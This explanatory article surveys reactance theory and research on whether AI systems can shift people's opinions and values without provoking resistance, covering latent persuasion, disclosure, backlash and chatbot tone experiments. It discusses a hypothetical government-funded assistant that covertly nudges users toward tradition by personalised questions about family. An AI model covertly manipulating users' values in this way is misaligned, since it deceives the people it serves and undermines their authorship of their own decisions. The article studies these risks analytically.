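# Psychological reactance and backfire effects when AI is used to change people's values

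## What reactance, backfire and value change mean

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone has threatened or taken away. It may be the freedom to do something, such as smoke in a bar, or to make up one's own mind about smoking. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and researchers in health, marketing and politics have since used it to explain why pressure often fails to persuade people and sometimes has the opposite effect. AI systems are a new kind of case for the theory because a chatbot can discuss a person's religion, politics or ambitions with them privately, politely and at length, and might change what they care about without their ever feeling pushed.

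Brehm started by asking why a child sometimes does the opposite of what a parent asks, why a person might dislike receiving a favor, and why propaganda so often fails. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015) open their review of the field, *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, by quoting these questions.

### The four steps of reactance

*Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), sets out Brehm's theory of reactance in four steps, which can be illustrated by a man whose doctor tells him he must give up meat. First, the man believes he is free to eat what he likes, which in the theory means that he knows about the option and feels able to take it. Second, he perceives the doctor's "must" as a threat to that freedom. Third, the threat produces reactance, an unpleasant state that researchers usually measure as a blend of anger and silent counterargument.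 Fourth, he acts to get the freedom back, perhaps by ordering a steak.

The first step rules some people out, because in the theory, someone who has never thought of religion as a matter of choice has no freedom of religion to defend. The second step is easier to meet than it sounds. A ban eliminates a freedom, but Brehm also counted milder things as threats, including any attempt at social influence. A gift can be a threat if the recipient feels pressure to give something back. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) points out that advice in the listener's interests, or a message the listener already agrees with, can also be a threat.

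The strength of reactance depends mainly on how important the freedom is and how large the threat to it seems. Stephen Worchel's encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes a 1977 experiment in which Sharon Brehm and Marcia Weinraub tested both factors together on two-year-olds. They put a toy behind a low or high barrier and offered beside it either a similar toy or a different one, which made losing access to the first matter more. Children were more likely to go for the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the other toy was different. With adults, the threat is usually verbal, and it seems larger when the speaker uses commanding words such as "must" or appears to be trying to persuade them. Jack Brehm also expected more reactance when one threat implies others to come, though Rosenberg and colleagues describe research on the number of threatened freedoms as sparse.

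People try to restore a threatened freedom in several ways. The most direct is to do the forbidden thing or adopt the forbidden opinion, which researchers call a boomerang effect. A person who cannot do that may get some relief from watching someone else do it, or may come to find the forbidden option more attractive. Others decide that the source of the threat is biased, incompetent or unpleasant. Sometimes people stop trying to restore the freedom. In work that Steindl and colleagues review, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found that people reacted against restrictions that might not take effect, but rationalized those that were certain to. This suggests that an imposition may provoke less reactance once it looks permanent.

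### An early test on opinions

*Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) is the classic experiment extending reactance research from objects, such as toys and steaks, to opinions. Sensenig and Brehm recruited 99 women studying psychology at Duke University and tested them in pairs. Each student rated her agreement with a list of statements on a 31-point scale, then learned that she would write short essays on five of them and that her partner would choose which side they both argued. The first statement was that federal aid to church-run schools should end.

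The experimenter then sent each student a note that appeared to come from her partner. A third of the students got a polite note saying the partner would prefer to take a certain side "if it's all right with you." The rest got an order that read "I've decided we will both agree with this" (or disagree). Half of the students who got the order expected no more notes, while the other half expected one before each remaining essay. The side in the note was always the one the student already favored. Each student rated the statement again before writing anything.

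Students who got the polite note moved 1.37 points further toward their original side. Those who got a single order moved 0.27 points away from it, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Those who expected orders on all five essays moved 4.17 points away. They retreated from their own opinion because someone else had commanded that opinion, and did so on a form they had no reason to think the partner would see.

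This result is vivid but fragile. Each group had only about 30 students. The comparison group also got a note, so the experiment does not show what students would have thought without one. At least one later attempt using the same procedure failed to reproduce the pattern. Sensenig and Brehm wrote that reactance probably weakens persuasion more often than reversing it, because a message may also contain good arguments, come from an expert, or concern something the listener does not care much about.

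### Knowing that someone is persuading you

People can easily tell when they are being given an order, but they usually have to work out that someone is trying to persuade them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. One example is a shopper's knowledge that salespeople tend to compliment customers just before naming the price.

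The model's central idea is that recognizing a tactic changes the meaning of what one has already seen or heard. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant page on the review site Yelp that lacks a hygiene grade. Readers who don't think about the gap assume it is an oversight or a glitch, but those who consider why somebody might leave the grade out see something more sinister. The same could presumably happen with a remembered conversation if a person learned afterward what the other party had been trying to do.

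Persuasion knowledge therefore often supplies the second of Brehm's steps, since it is hard to feel that someone is making up your mind for you without noticing the attempt. But people who recognize persuasion do not always resist it. *Beyond Skepticism*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports four studies in which people who drew on their persuasion knowledge could find a message more credible. For example, a patient may recognize that a nurse is trying to persuade her to get vaccinated and welcome it.

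Fransen and colleagues identify three motives for resisting persuasion: a threat to freedom, which produces reactance; reluctance to change; and concern about being deceived. Reluctance to change is probably stronger for beliefs tied to a person's identity. Concern about deception differs from reactance because people can object to being tricked even when the trick leaves all their options open. Fransen and colleagues also distinguish motivated resistance from a simple failure to persuade, as when a message changes nobody's mind because it is dull.

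### Attitudes and values

Most persuasion research measures attitudes. An attitude is a favorable or unfavorable view of a particular thing, and Haddock and Maio give their own liking for the Toronto Maple Leafs hockey team as an example. Values are broader. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Almost everyone attaches some importance to success, safety and kindness, but people differ in how they rank them. A person's ranking is usually called their value priorities.

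Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, identified ten basic values and arranged them in a circle, so that neighbors express similar motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two lines of opposition cross the circle:

- Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) stands opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power and achievement) stands opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature).

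The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports supporting evidence from 82 countries.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, give an example of conflicting values. Someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner wants to stay where they are. In Schwartz's terms, achievement favors taking the job and benevolence favors staying. The person can decide by giving one value more weight without abandoning the other. An adviser who talked mostly about career prospects could change which value gets more weight without recommending anything.

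A person's value priorities are related to many of their attitudes, so changing a priority would matter more than changing an opinion about a single policy. Schwartz analyzed answers from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey of 2002–3. People who ranked conformity and tradition high were less likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, and those who ranked universalism or hedonism high were more likely to agree. These correlations do not establish that changing someone's priorities would also change the attitude.

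"Value change" can also mean a change in a person's overall ranking of values or in the priorities active during one particular decision. The overall ranking usually shifts slowly, over years, and often without any persuader. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. The priorities active during a decision respond to whatever has just come to mind. Rahman and colleagues stress that a short conversation could change these priorities without changing the overall ranking. Measuring values five minutes after a chat is therefore not enough to show a lasting change.

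### Telling the outcomes apart

To see how to distinguish persuasion, resistance and backfire, suppose a regional government wants young adults to value tradition more relative to novelty. Researchers score each person from 0 (always prefers novelty) to 100 (always prefers tradition), then randomly divide them into three groups, each with a starting average of 40. The control group reads nothing, the second group reads an essay in favor of tradition, and the third reads the same essay with forceful phrases added, such as "you must" and "no decent person could disagree".

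A month later the control group averages 43, perhaps because a national holiday fell in between. The group with the plain essay averages 53. The essay's effect is therefore 10 points rather than 13, since the average would have risen 3 points without it. The effect of the commands depends on the last group's average.

| Final average with commands | Difference from control (43) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
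| 53 | +10 | Persuasion, as strong as with the plain essay |
| 47 | +4 | Persuasion weakened by resistance |
| 43 | 0 | No effect |
| 38 | −5 | Backfire |

Both comparison groups are necessary. If the last group ended at 41, a researcher who looked only at before and after would report a one-point gain, even though the group finished two points below people who had read nothing, which is a small backfire effect. Without the plain-essay group, a researcher who saw a score of 47 would think the essay was weak and couldn't tell that the commands had lowered the score by 6 points. Averages can also mislead, because a result of "no effect" may come from half the readers moving up and half moving down.

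These numbers don't measure how readers now feel toward the government. Suppose the commanding essay worked in full and the last group finished at 53, but their trust in the government fell from 60 to 35 while the control group's trust stayed level, and some of them organized a protest. That would be persuasion with backlash, meaning hostility or organized opposition toward whoever tried to exert the influence. People can also move away from the position being urged on them without backlash. In the Duke experiment, students who retreated furthest from their own opinion rated the bossy partner 21.4 out of 31 for likability, against 22.9 for the polite one, a difference well within chance. Backlash can also come from people who never received the message. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people felt reactance after watching or reading about a restriction on somebody else.

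### If nobody perceives a threat

In Brehm's theory, reactance begins when a person perceives a threat to their freedom, whatever the persuader intends. One widely used questionnaire asks people whether a message threatened their freedom to choose, and whether it tried to decide for them, manipulate them or pressure them. Someone who had spent a pleasant half hour with a helpful assistant, and hadn't noticed any attempt to persuade them, would presumably answer no to all four questions. According to the theory, they would then feel no reactance and have no freedom to restore.

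Values may be especially exposed to influence that people don't notice. Schwartz (2022) notes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mostly when two values they cherish conflict. A person can usually tell when someone is arguing against their party, but may not notice an adviser giving slightly more space to career than to family over many conversations.

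Such influence could still fail, because people keep their other motives for resisting and the arguments may be weak. "Perceives" may also cover more than conscious noticing, since Fransen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can use persuasion knowledge automatically. And a threat that nobody perceives today may become obvious later, when a journalist or a leaked document reveals who designed the assistant and why. If reactance needs a perceived threat, we still need to know what happens to people's values when they perceive none, and what happens when they find out.

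## Three answers to whether subtle AI persuasion escapes resistance

Suppose the regional government that wanted young adults to value tradition replaces its essays with a free AI assistant that it funds. The assistant helps people with job applications and moving plans, and never argues for tradition. But when a user mentions a job abroad, it asks how her grandparents feel about her leaving, and it remembers which family stories she responds to. One forecast is that users come to care more about tradition because they never see anything to resist. Another is that the plan works until a newspaper publishes the government's instructions to the developer, and users then turn against the government more strongly than if it had argued openly. A third is that hardly anyone's values change and people soon forget the scandal.

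Researchers have argued for each forecast, at least in part. Most were writing about opinions, elections or advertising rather than values, so it matters which steps of each argument they endorse.

### Nobody resists what they don't notice

The first forecast gets its fullest theoretical support from philosophy. Philosophers have described manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as pressure that stops short of force, and as trickery. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, are closest to the trickery view but define manipulation as hidden influence. In their account, a manipulator deliberately affects someone's decision in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, usually by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides.

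They illustrate the difference with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them by pointing out that summer shoppers come in after dinner, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening to fire them. In both cases the staff know what she is doing, and even those who give in to the threat have decided to do so. If she threatens to fire them but has no power to do it, she is manipulating them, because they no longer understand the choice they are making.

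Another of their examples, about a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink, shows more clearly why awareness matters so much. If her friends put fine martinis in front of her, she can weigh the temptation and "attempt to mount defenses against it". In the second case, different friends, who want her to stay sober, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She decides not to drink and thinks the decision was all her own. Susser and colleagues count only the second case as manipulation, although she agrees with its aim.

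The argument that follows for AI has four steps:

1. People can weigh, discount or resist an attempt to influence them only if they are aware of it.
2. AI systems can influence people in ways that those people do not notice.
3. The more a system knows about someone, the better it can choose an approach that works on that person.
4. So AI can change people's values without meeting the resistance that an open attempt would meet.

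A group around Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell, specializes in the second step. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "latent persuasion" for what a writing assistant might do by making some opinions easier to express than others. For example, someone starts a sentence about social media, the assistant suggests a favorable ending, and she keeps it because it is handy. She may later take what she wrote as a sign of what she thinks. Naaman says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that this process "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", and in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* he calls it "the subtlest of manipulations".

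Subtle AI persuasion might not count as manipulation under the philosophers' definition, which requires a manipulator who intends to hide the influence. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model may favor certain opinions by accident. Intent hardly matters for reactance at first, since the user perceives no threat either way. It could matter a good deal once users discover the influence, because people may forgive a developer's mistake more easily than a government's plan.

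Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extend the worry from opinions to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. After an experiment in which people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot, they warn of "undetected and lasting manipulation of foundational moral values". However, they did not directly ask participants whether they had noticed any persuasion. They inferred that people were unaware of it from how likable and convincing they found the chatbots.

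For the third step, Susser and colleagues compare digital influence with the standard example of a nudge, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. The cafeteria treats every customer alike, while a digital service can learn that one customer buys when she is anxious and another when his friends have bought, and adjust what each one sees. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that people stop paying attention to a tool once they are used to it, much as a driver stops noticing the windshield. They expect influence to work better the more closely it fits the individual's weaknesses, a prediction that experiments can check.

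### Two objections about what has to be hidden

Several philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle's counterexample is Satan openly tempting Christ in the wilderness, and Anne Barnhill's is a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows she is being tempted or guilted either cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or can resist and doesn't, which makes it persuasion by bad reasons. That reply seems a bit hasty, since most people would call a habitual guilt-tripper manipulative. But the dispute is mostly about terminology and matters little for the question of resistance, because the target of a blatant guilt trip can see it and resent it whatever it is called.

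Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped popularize nudging, raises a harder objection by asking what exactly has to be out in the open. If a government prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packs, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues say no, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if alcohol companies had bribed officials to print them, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the same pictures would be hidden influence, because the public's reasonable guess about their purpose would be wrong.

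This answer is useful for AI because it distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, would leave the government's influence hidden, so users would still assume that the assistant asks about their grandparents to help them decide about the job. Only intent disclosure, which means telling people that the AI is trying to persuade them and of what, would correct that assumption.

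The weakest part of the argument is an assumption that often accompanies its first step, that people who know about an influence can defend themselves against it. Naaman's group expected that alerting people to a biased writing assistant would protect them, but it did not, as Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). "Nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. If people who know about the bias shift as much as people who don't, AI influence becomes more worrying, but secrecy can't explain why it works.

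Susser and colleagues had already given a partial answer in 2019. They wrote that merely notifying people won't neutralize manipulation, and that people also need to know who is manipulating them, how, and why. A general warning about bias gives them little of this information. But if people need to know that much to defend themselves, plenty of open persuasion will get past them too, and hiding it gives less of an advantage.

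They object to manipulation because they think it damages a person's authorship of her own decisions, even when it is well meant, so their case also doesn't depend on manipulation being powerful. They write that it remains a mystery how well the methods worked at Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that claimed to target voters' "inner demons". *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to their work, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims technology causes a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. The philosophical account therefore gives good reason to expect less resistance to hidden influence, but no basis for estimating how much people's values would change.

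### Discovery makes it worse

The same account suggests that hiding influence is risky, because the target may discover it. Susser and colleagues write that a coerced person "feels used", while a manipulated person "feels played". The martini lover would feel manipulated if she found out why her friends had posted those articles, and she might wonder which of her other recent decisions they had arranged. Friestad and Wright's model suggests that, after the leak, a user of the government's assistant would likewise remember its warm questions about her grandparents as a persuasion technique.

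Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add a reason to think that AI makes the reaction worse. They distinguish two penalties. The persuasion penalty is the harsher judgment people pass on a political campaign that tries to change their minds instead of informing them, and the explanation they favor is reactance. The AI penalty is the harsher judgment people pass when a campaign uses a chatbot to talk to them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain this one by people's expectation that someone who argues politics with them will mean it, or at least be answerable for it. A canvasser may be following a script, but she probably believes in the cause, and a voter can tell her to her face that she is wrong. A machine that persuades may look like "asymmetric, frictionless manipulation with no social skin in the game".

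Put together, these ideas support a prediction about covert influence:

1. When people learn that someone is trying to change their minds, they think worse of the attempt and of whoever is behind it.
2. They think worse of it still if an AI does the persuading.
3. Covert influence on large numbers of people is likely to come to light.
4. People who discover it will resent the concealment on top of the persuasion.
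5. So hidden AI persuasion ends up provoking a worse reaction than open persuasion would have.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found both penalties in the United States and Britain, which supports the first two steps, but their experiments do not test the other three. The researchers described a possible campaign contact to each participant and stated openly whether a human or a chatbot would be in touch, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. Participants did not talk to a chatbot or discover anything that had been hidden from them. The claim that people penalize AI persuasion more if they find out about it later is therefore an inference from how they react when they already know about it. The inference is plausible because concern about being deceived is itself a motive for resistance. A direct test would compare people who knew the AI's aim from the start with people who learned it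 afterward.

The fourth step also assumes that grievances add up, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch explain why they might not. When people form an overall impression, they tend to average the bad features rather than add them, and something that already looks bad has less room to look worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch still predicted that AI would amplify the persuasion penalty, but their results did not support this. They studied AI and persuasive intent, but the same could be true of concealment. Someone already appalled that her government uses a chatbot to change her values may be only slightly more appalled that it does so in secret.

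How likely people are to discover the influence depends on how it works. If a government gives a developer written instructions, those instructions can leak. If a slant came unintentionally from the training data, there may be no document to leak, and Jakesch and colleagues note that even a system's developers may not know which opinions it favors.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "a worse reaction" could mean backlash or a backfire effect. A user who is furious about the leak may by then sincerely care more about her grandparents than about the job abroad, or she may decide that her attachment to tradition was never hers and reject it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured how people judged the outreach and the organizations behind it, so their results are relevant to backlash but provide little evidence about whether changed values would change back.

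AI persuasion may provoke a backlash even if it doesn't influence anyone. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that most people will learn about it from news coverage and public debate, without ever encountering it themselves. Cambridge Analytica is a partial precedent: it provoked outrage in several countries, though its effect on voters remained unknown. A would-be manipulator could therefore face a scandal without having changed anyone's views.

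### Most persuasion is weak, and people are hard to reach

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock gives reasons to doubt both of these fears. Drawing on many survey experiments, he argues that people who receive new information about a political issue usually move a little toward the position it supports, and that opponents of the position move about as far as its supporters. He finds little sign of backfire.

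In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are harder to fool than they seem. He reasons that humans could not have come to depend so heavily on communication without good ways of filtering it. People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well disposed toward them, and judge the arguments. He thinks this is why so much propaganda and advertising fails.

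Mercier's account challenges the idea that people have no defense against influence they don't notice, because they can compare a claim with their existing beliefs without realizing that anyone is trying to persuade them. He also argues that people who cannot use their more sophisticated checks fall back on stubbornness rather than gullibility. On that view, the assistant's hints about grandparents would have little effect on a user who is set on leaving, whether or not she recognized them as persuasion.

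*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) adds a more practical obstacle. It draws on John Zaller's point that a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Most AI persuasion experiments pay participants to talk to the chatbot, so they don't test whether people would choose to do so. A real campaign has to win their attention first. A video advertisement can interrupt people who wanted to watch something else, but a chatbot needs them to choose to have a conversation.

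To estimate the cost of chatbot persuasion, Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a political chatbot, and calculated the cost of paying people to chat through Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video advertising. But both ways of recruiting people had limited reach. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and few people who saw the Meta advertisements started a conversation.

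The comparison's assumptions also favor the chatbot. The researchers assumed that it would work as well outside the experiment as inside, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%. Using that figure in the same calculation lowers the cost of video advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's.

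The skeptical argument, then, runs as follows:

1. Persuasion usually moves people slightly in the intended direction and seldom backfires.
2. People check what they hear against what they already believe, whether or not they notice a persuader.
3. Persuasion affects only the people who receive it, and their attention is expensive.
4. So subtle AI persuasion will neither change many people's values very much nor provoke much resistance.

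Coppock and Mercier endorse less of this answer than the summary suggests. Coppock's evidence concerns attitudes toward policies, mostly among Americans, and his central claim is that persuasion works on nearly everybody, but only a little. That counts heavily against fears of backfire. It is less reassuring about influence, because an assistant that people consult every day has many chances to shift their views slightly. Mercier thinks people change their minds when someone they have reason to trust gives them good arguments. An assistant that has correctly answered users' questions about taxes and rashes for a year has given them reason to trust it. Both books appeared before chatbots were widely used, so neither author was making a claim about them there.

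Kalla and two of his coauthors have since moved partway toward the other side. In 2025 their team judged that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but warned that this might change. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models outperform campaign advertisements and described the models as "a potential threat to democratic societies". They still measured opinions about policies, and did so right after the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the models can change values.

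They also suggest that as people come to rely on AI for political information and advice, whoever controls the systems people already use won't need to pay for their attention. The cost argument therefore applies well to a campaign that has to lure voters to its own chatbot, but poorly to a company whose assistant people open every morning or a regional government whose assistant is free and good at job applications.

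### The questions that would settle it

These positions overlap more than the opening forecasts suggest. Hidden influence could work for years and then blow up, and a weak effect could still cause a large scandal. What separates them is a set of factual disagreements:

1. How much persuasion does reactance prevent? If open pressure costs a persuader little, hiding the pressure gains little.
2. Do persuasion and correction often push people further from the position urged? If they rarely do, an open attempt risks failure more than reversal, and the prediction that discovery will reverse people's values needs some special reason why being deceived is different.
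3. Does pressure on a whole culture or religion produce a stronger defense than an argument about a policy? Coppock's findings might not carry over to the values people build an identity around.
4. Does AI persuade better when it hides its identity or purpose, or when it personalizes its messages? The case for unnoticed influence predicts that it does.
5. Do people notice AI influence, and does noticing protect them? Mercier's filters should give some protection either way.
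6. Can conversations with AI change a person's value priorities, and for how long? If they change only opinions, or change values only for an afternoon, the skeptics are right about the main danger.
7. When people find out afterward, do their values stay changed, return to where they were, or move past that point? The prediction of a worse reaction needs a comparison with people who knew from the start.
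8. Whom do people blame? They might turn on the sponsor, the AI company, AI in general or the value itself, and only the last of these would defeat what the government was trying to do.

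## How strongly do people react to pressure?

Hiding pressure is worth the effort only if open pressure provokes substantial resistance. Researchers can now roughly estimate this resistance, mostly from experiments on health advice. For almost forty years they had no agreed way to do so, because Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly.

Researchers inferred reactance from behavior instead of measuring it directly. As a result, according to Reynolds-Tylus (2019) in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, they too often blamed reactance when a message failed, without knowing whether anyone had felt it.

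### Measuring anger and counterargument

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a measure of reactance that others soon adopted. In two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, people read either a forceful or a milder message. They then rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them feel, from 0 ("none of this feeling") to 4 ("a great deal"), and wrote down what they had been thinking. Coders split these notes into single thoughts, removed emotions and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained. For example, they would count "Nobody flosses every day" but not "I'm hungry".

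Researchers measure perceived threat separately, using the questionnaire about pressure and manipulation, because bad grammar or an ugly font can annoy readers who don't feel pushed.

Dillard and Shen used their data to compare four accounts of reactance. It might be only anger, only counterargument, both working separately, or a single underlying state that shows up as both, as flu shows up as fever and aches. The last account, called the intertwined model, fitted best for both topics. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025), an experiment with 955 people, found strong support for the idea that perceived threat comes before reactance.

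The measure is still crude. Reynolds-Tylus cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people. It supported the intertwined model but found that anger and negative thoughts correlate at only .31. Rains's estimates imply that the shared state explains about 38% of the variation in anger and 27% of the variation in negative thoughts, so most of what the two scales measure is something else. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that Brehm defined reactance as a motivation, while the standard measure records a feeling and some thoughts. A reader could be irritated and argumentative without wanting any freedom back.

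### What forceful language costs

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language correlated modestly with reactance (r = .20). If one person reads a forceful message and another reads a mild one, the first will report more reactance about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stressing the benefits of following advice rather than the harms of ignoring it made no detectable difference to reactance.

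Angrier readers were less persuaded (a correlation of −.23), and so were readers with more negative thoughts (−.18). Forceful language correlated with anger at .21 and with negative thoughts at .17. Multiplying each pair of correlations gives a rough estimate of how much forceful language reduces persuasion through reactance. The result is about −.05 for anger (.21 × −.23) and about −.03 for negative thoughts (.17 × −.18). Adding these would count some of the same reaction twice, but even the total is only −.08.

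Suppose scores in the earlier example of the essay on tradition have a standard deviation of 20 points, so about two-thirds of people score within 20 points of the average. An effect of −.05 would lower the average by about 2 points. If the plain essay raised scores by 10 points, the version with commands would still raise them by about 8.

This calculation assumes that anger makes people harder to persuade. Experimenters can randomly assign messages but not anger, and people who already disliked the advice may be angrier about it. In that case, the true loss in persuasion is smaller. The calculation also combines averages from different sets of studies, and it omits other effects forceful wording might have, such as making advice clearer or making its author look incompetent.

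Reactions can also vary a lot around the average. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found results that broadly fit reactance theory but were very uneven. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link from reactance to persuasion was consistent but weak, and that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, an organ donation experiment with 1,350 people, average anger was almost the same after the threatening message (1.82) as after the milder one about benefits (1.81).

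This evidence has a larger gap for anyone interested in hidden influence. Nearly all these experiments compare a forceful message with a mild one, and readers can recognize both as persuasion. The estimate therefore omits any reactance that readers feel toward the mild message just because they recognize it as persuasion.

In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) showed 4,013 British adults either a gentle animated story about eating less sugar or a video about something else. On a five-point scale, reactance averaged 1.99 after the sugar story and 1.56 after a video about earthquakes. That gap is, if anything, wider than the typical gap between forceful and mild wording, so hiding a message's purpose might reduce reactance as much as removing its commands would. But the father in the sugar story dies of complications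 from diabetes, which could produce negative thoughts unrelated to reactance, and a video about sunscreen scored only 1.76. Even after the sugar story, the average viewer disagreed that it had made them angry or critical.

### Who reacts most, and what softens it

Some people feel pressured more easily than others. Psychologists call this tendency trait reactance and usually measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion" and "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." Reynolds-Tylus reports that high scorers perceive more threat in persuasive messages, and that the trait predicts which adolescents start smoking. It is less clear whether forceful wording widens the gap between high and low scorers. Dillard and Shen found that it did for flossing but not for drinking,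 and later studies have been similarly mixed.

The simplest way to soften a message is to replace "must" with words like "perhaps" and "consider". Another way is to add a postscript such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." In one experiment, the postscript made college students feel less threatened by a message about exercise. In another, it helped only when the message was forceful. In a study of radio advertisements for organ donation, it had no effect, though that postscript was under ten words long. Offering a real choice also seems to help. Students felt less threatened when a message on skin cancer suggested sunscreen or protective clothing than when it suggested only one of them.

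*Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change their own settings, found that people reported more anger and more negative thoughts when a change came without a clear justification.

Stories may persuade partly because people don't notice that they are meant to. Emily Moyer-Gusé and Robin Nabi showed students either a television drama or a factual program about teenage pregnancy. Students who watched the drama perceived less intent to persuade. Those who perceived less intent reported less reactance, and those with less reactance had stronger intentions to practice safer sex, both immediately and two weeks later. This is about as close as health research comes to testing hidden persuasion, and it favors the view that people resist less when they don't notice the attempt. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the program, so the links between perceived intent,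 reactance and safer-sex intentions could have other causes.

Reducing reactance does not always increase persuasion. *Responses to Position-Disconfirming Meta-Advice* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people should advise others to get vaccinated. Participants reacted less against advice that contradicted their view when it was paired with advice that supported their view. But the pairing also made the contrary view seem less widely shared, which weakened its appeal.

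People can also feel freer without acting any differently. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, telling participants how to refuse a request made them feel freer to refuse than telling them they had the right to. The second of the two studies found no clear effect on how many complied, and any effect is probably small. An assistant that constantly reminds users that the choice is theirs might therefore make them less wary without reducing its influence on them.

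### Blunt, polite and clumsy chatbots

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested these ideas with a chatbot. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine that they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eat better, save money, fly less or vote, but were about to lapse. Each person told a chatbot about the planned lapse in two such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies and was instructed to always steer the user back to the sensible behavior, in one of three styles.

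The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions. The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage, letting a criticism slip and then correcting itself, as when it described a user as splurging on "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

| Style | Threat to freedom | Anger | Persuasiveness | Answers stating an intention to change |
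|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 22% |

Participants gave the ratings on seven-point scales, and the last column comes from their written answers about what they would now do. The polite chatbot did best on every measure in the table. The threat scale includes the item "The message tried to manipulate me", so people saw less manipulation in the polite chatbot even though it had the same goal as the others. Some thought it was working in their interests.

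The gap between 11% and 33% is much larger than the meta-analyses suggest, but tone may not explain all of it. The direct chatbot often gave orders without a reason, while the polite one sometimes gave a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint. Participants were also describing what they would do in an imaginary situation. Perceived threat can't be the whole explanation either, since verbal leakage felt as threatening as direct orders but persuaded people better. Some participants found the verbal leakage funny or compared it to a sarcastic friend.

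Politeness also had a drawback, as people called the polite chatbot bland, and one said they would "probably just forget about it". Blandness would matter more over months of use than it did in an eight-minute study.

### Weaker persuasion or reversal?

The correlations in this research show that forceful messages provoke more reactance than mild ones and that people who feel more reactance are less persuaded. In the tradition example, a fall from a 10-point gain to an 8-point gain would be consistent with both findings. Accounts of the research often claim more than this. *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of Li and Shi's work, describes forceful language as driving audiences to do the exact opposite of what it asks, which the correlations don't establish.

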